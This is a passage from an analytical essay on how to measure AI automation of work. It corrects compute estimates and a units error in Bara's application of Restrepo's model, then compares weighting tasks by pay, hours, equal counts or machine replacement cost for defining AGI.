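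Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, applies the model to physical tasks that need far more computing power than mental ones. Restrepo's model already includes physical work and lets *α* differ by task, so Bara is wrong to say that he relaxes an assumption that all tasks are equally hard to automate. He instead adds the possibility that some essential physical tasks stay impossible for machines, or that the supply of computing power stops growing. In either case, workers keep a lasting share of income, which is half in his example where output depends equally on mental and physical work.

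Bara's estimate of the computing power needed for dexterous robot work, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, needs correcting. He cites Erdil's article on Moravec's paradox, but it contains no such figure. Erdil's estimate for the whole brain is lower, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶. Restrepo quotes higher estimates for the brain, up to 10¹⁸, so Bara's range isn't absurd.

Bara's worked example also contains a units error. He puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations a second, then uses 10²² operations a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the yearly figure should be about 3 × 10²⁹. The example also counts the whole world's computing capacity but only a billion hours of human work a year, or about 500,000 full-time jobs. The table shows how these choices affect the result if capacity grows by 22% a year, as he assumes.

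| Assumptions | Years until there is enough computing power for all physical work |
|---|---|
| Bara's example | 92 |
| Capacity converted correctly | 6 |
| Converted, with a billion full-time workers | 44 |
| Converted, with a billion workers and Erdil's estimates for the brain | 4 to 27 |

If capacity doubled every year, the 44 years would shrink to about 13. None of these figures is a useful forecast, since robots lack more than computing power. The calculation also leaves out the robot's body, its repairs and the person who supervises it, all of which a realistic replacement cost would have to include.

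### Choosing between the weights

The same two systems can get very different scores depending on which weights researchers choose. In the last row of this table, the hypothetical cost of matching an hour of human work by machine is $5 for desk work, $20 for driving and packing, and $80 for cleaning and care.

| Weights, paid work only | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 52% | 38% |
| Hours | 27% | 63% |
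| The three kinds of work count equally | 30% | 60% |
| Machine replacement cost | 3% | 87% |

Pay is the best weight for questions about money. A finance ministry that relies on income tax needs to know which wages are at risk, and a company deciding what to automate first needs to know what each hour costs it. Official statistics also make wage bills easy to calculate for whole occupations. Pay is a much weaker basis for ranking capabilities, because it also depends on how scarce workers are.

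Weighting tasks by hours suits questions about how many people will be affected, such as when a government plans retraining, because a cleaner's working week is as long as a lawyer's. But nobody routinely records how workers divide their time among tasks. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated this for nearly 18,000 tasks. They took how often people do each task from O*NET's surveys, and had a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer to do once. They then calculated durations that fitted those judgements and added up to a normal working day. The results can differ greatly from a count of tasks. Language models could help with 44% of massage therapists' tasks, mostly planning and record-keeping, but these take up only 16% of their working time. Weighting by time also changed 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed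 to language models.

Projects that take people longer aren't necessarily harder for AI models, however. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones in the Remote Labor Index, where the best score had risen to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly.

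Giving every task the same weight is best for measuring breadth. If "general" means being able to do many different things, a job such as bomb disposal should count even though few people do it. But the score depends on how finely somebody divides the work into tasks. If the desk work in the invented economy were listed as five tasks, and the other two kinds of work as one each, A's score would rise from 30% to 64% and B's would fall from 60% to 26%.

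Replacement cost is the only one of these weights that gives direct credit for difficulty, so it is closest to what Moravec was describing. It has two serious problems. No price exists for work that no machine can do, which is the hardest work for machines. The weight also shrinks as machines improve, so an engineer who halved the cost of a cleaning robot would halve the credit for cleaning. Freezing the costs in a base year would fix the second problem but not the first.

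Researchers can also publish separate scores and leave the weighting to readers. Mazeika and colleagues report the share of projects completed, the dollars earned, the fall in cost and a chess-style rating. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office work, gives each task both an estimated market price and the time a junior worker needs for it, so readers can weight the results by either. Separate scores for desk work, driving and cleaning would show that A and B have different strengths, which the combined scores in the table hide. They also make it easy to see when one system is at least as good as another at everything, in which case there is no need to argue about weights.

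A promise like the one in OpenAI's Charter depends on a yes-or-no answer, which a list of scores doesn't provide by itself. One solution would be to require a system to pass under each of several sets of fixed weights. If AGI were defined as a system that can do more than half of all paid work, measured both by pay and by hours, neither A nor B would qualify.
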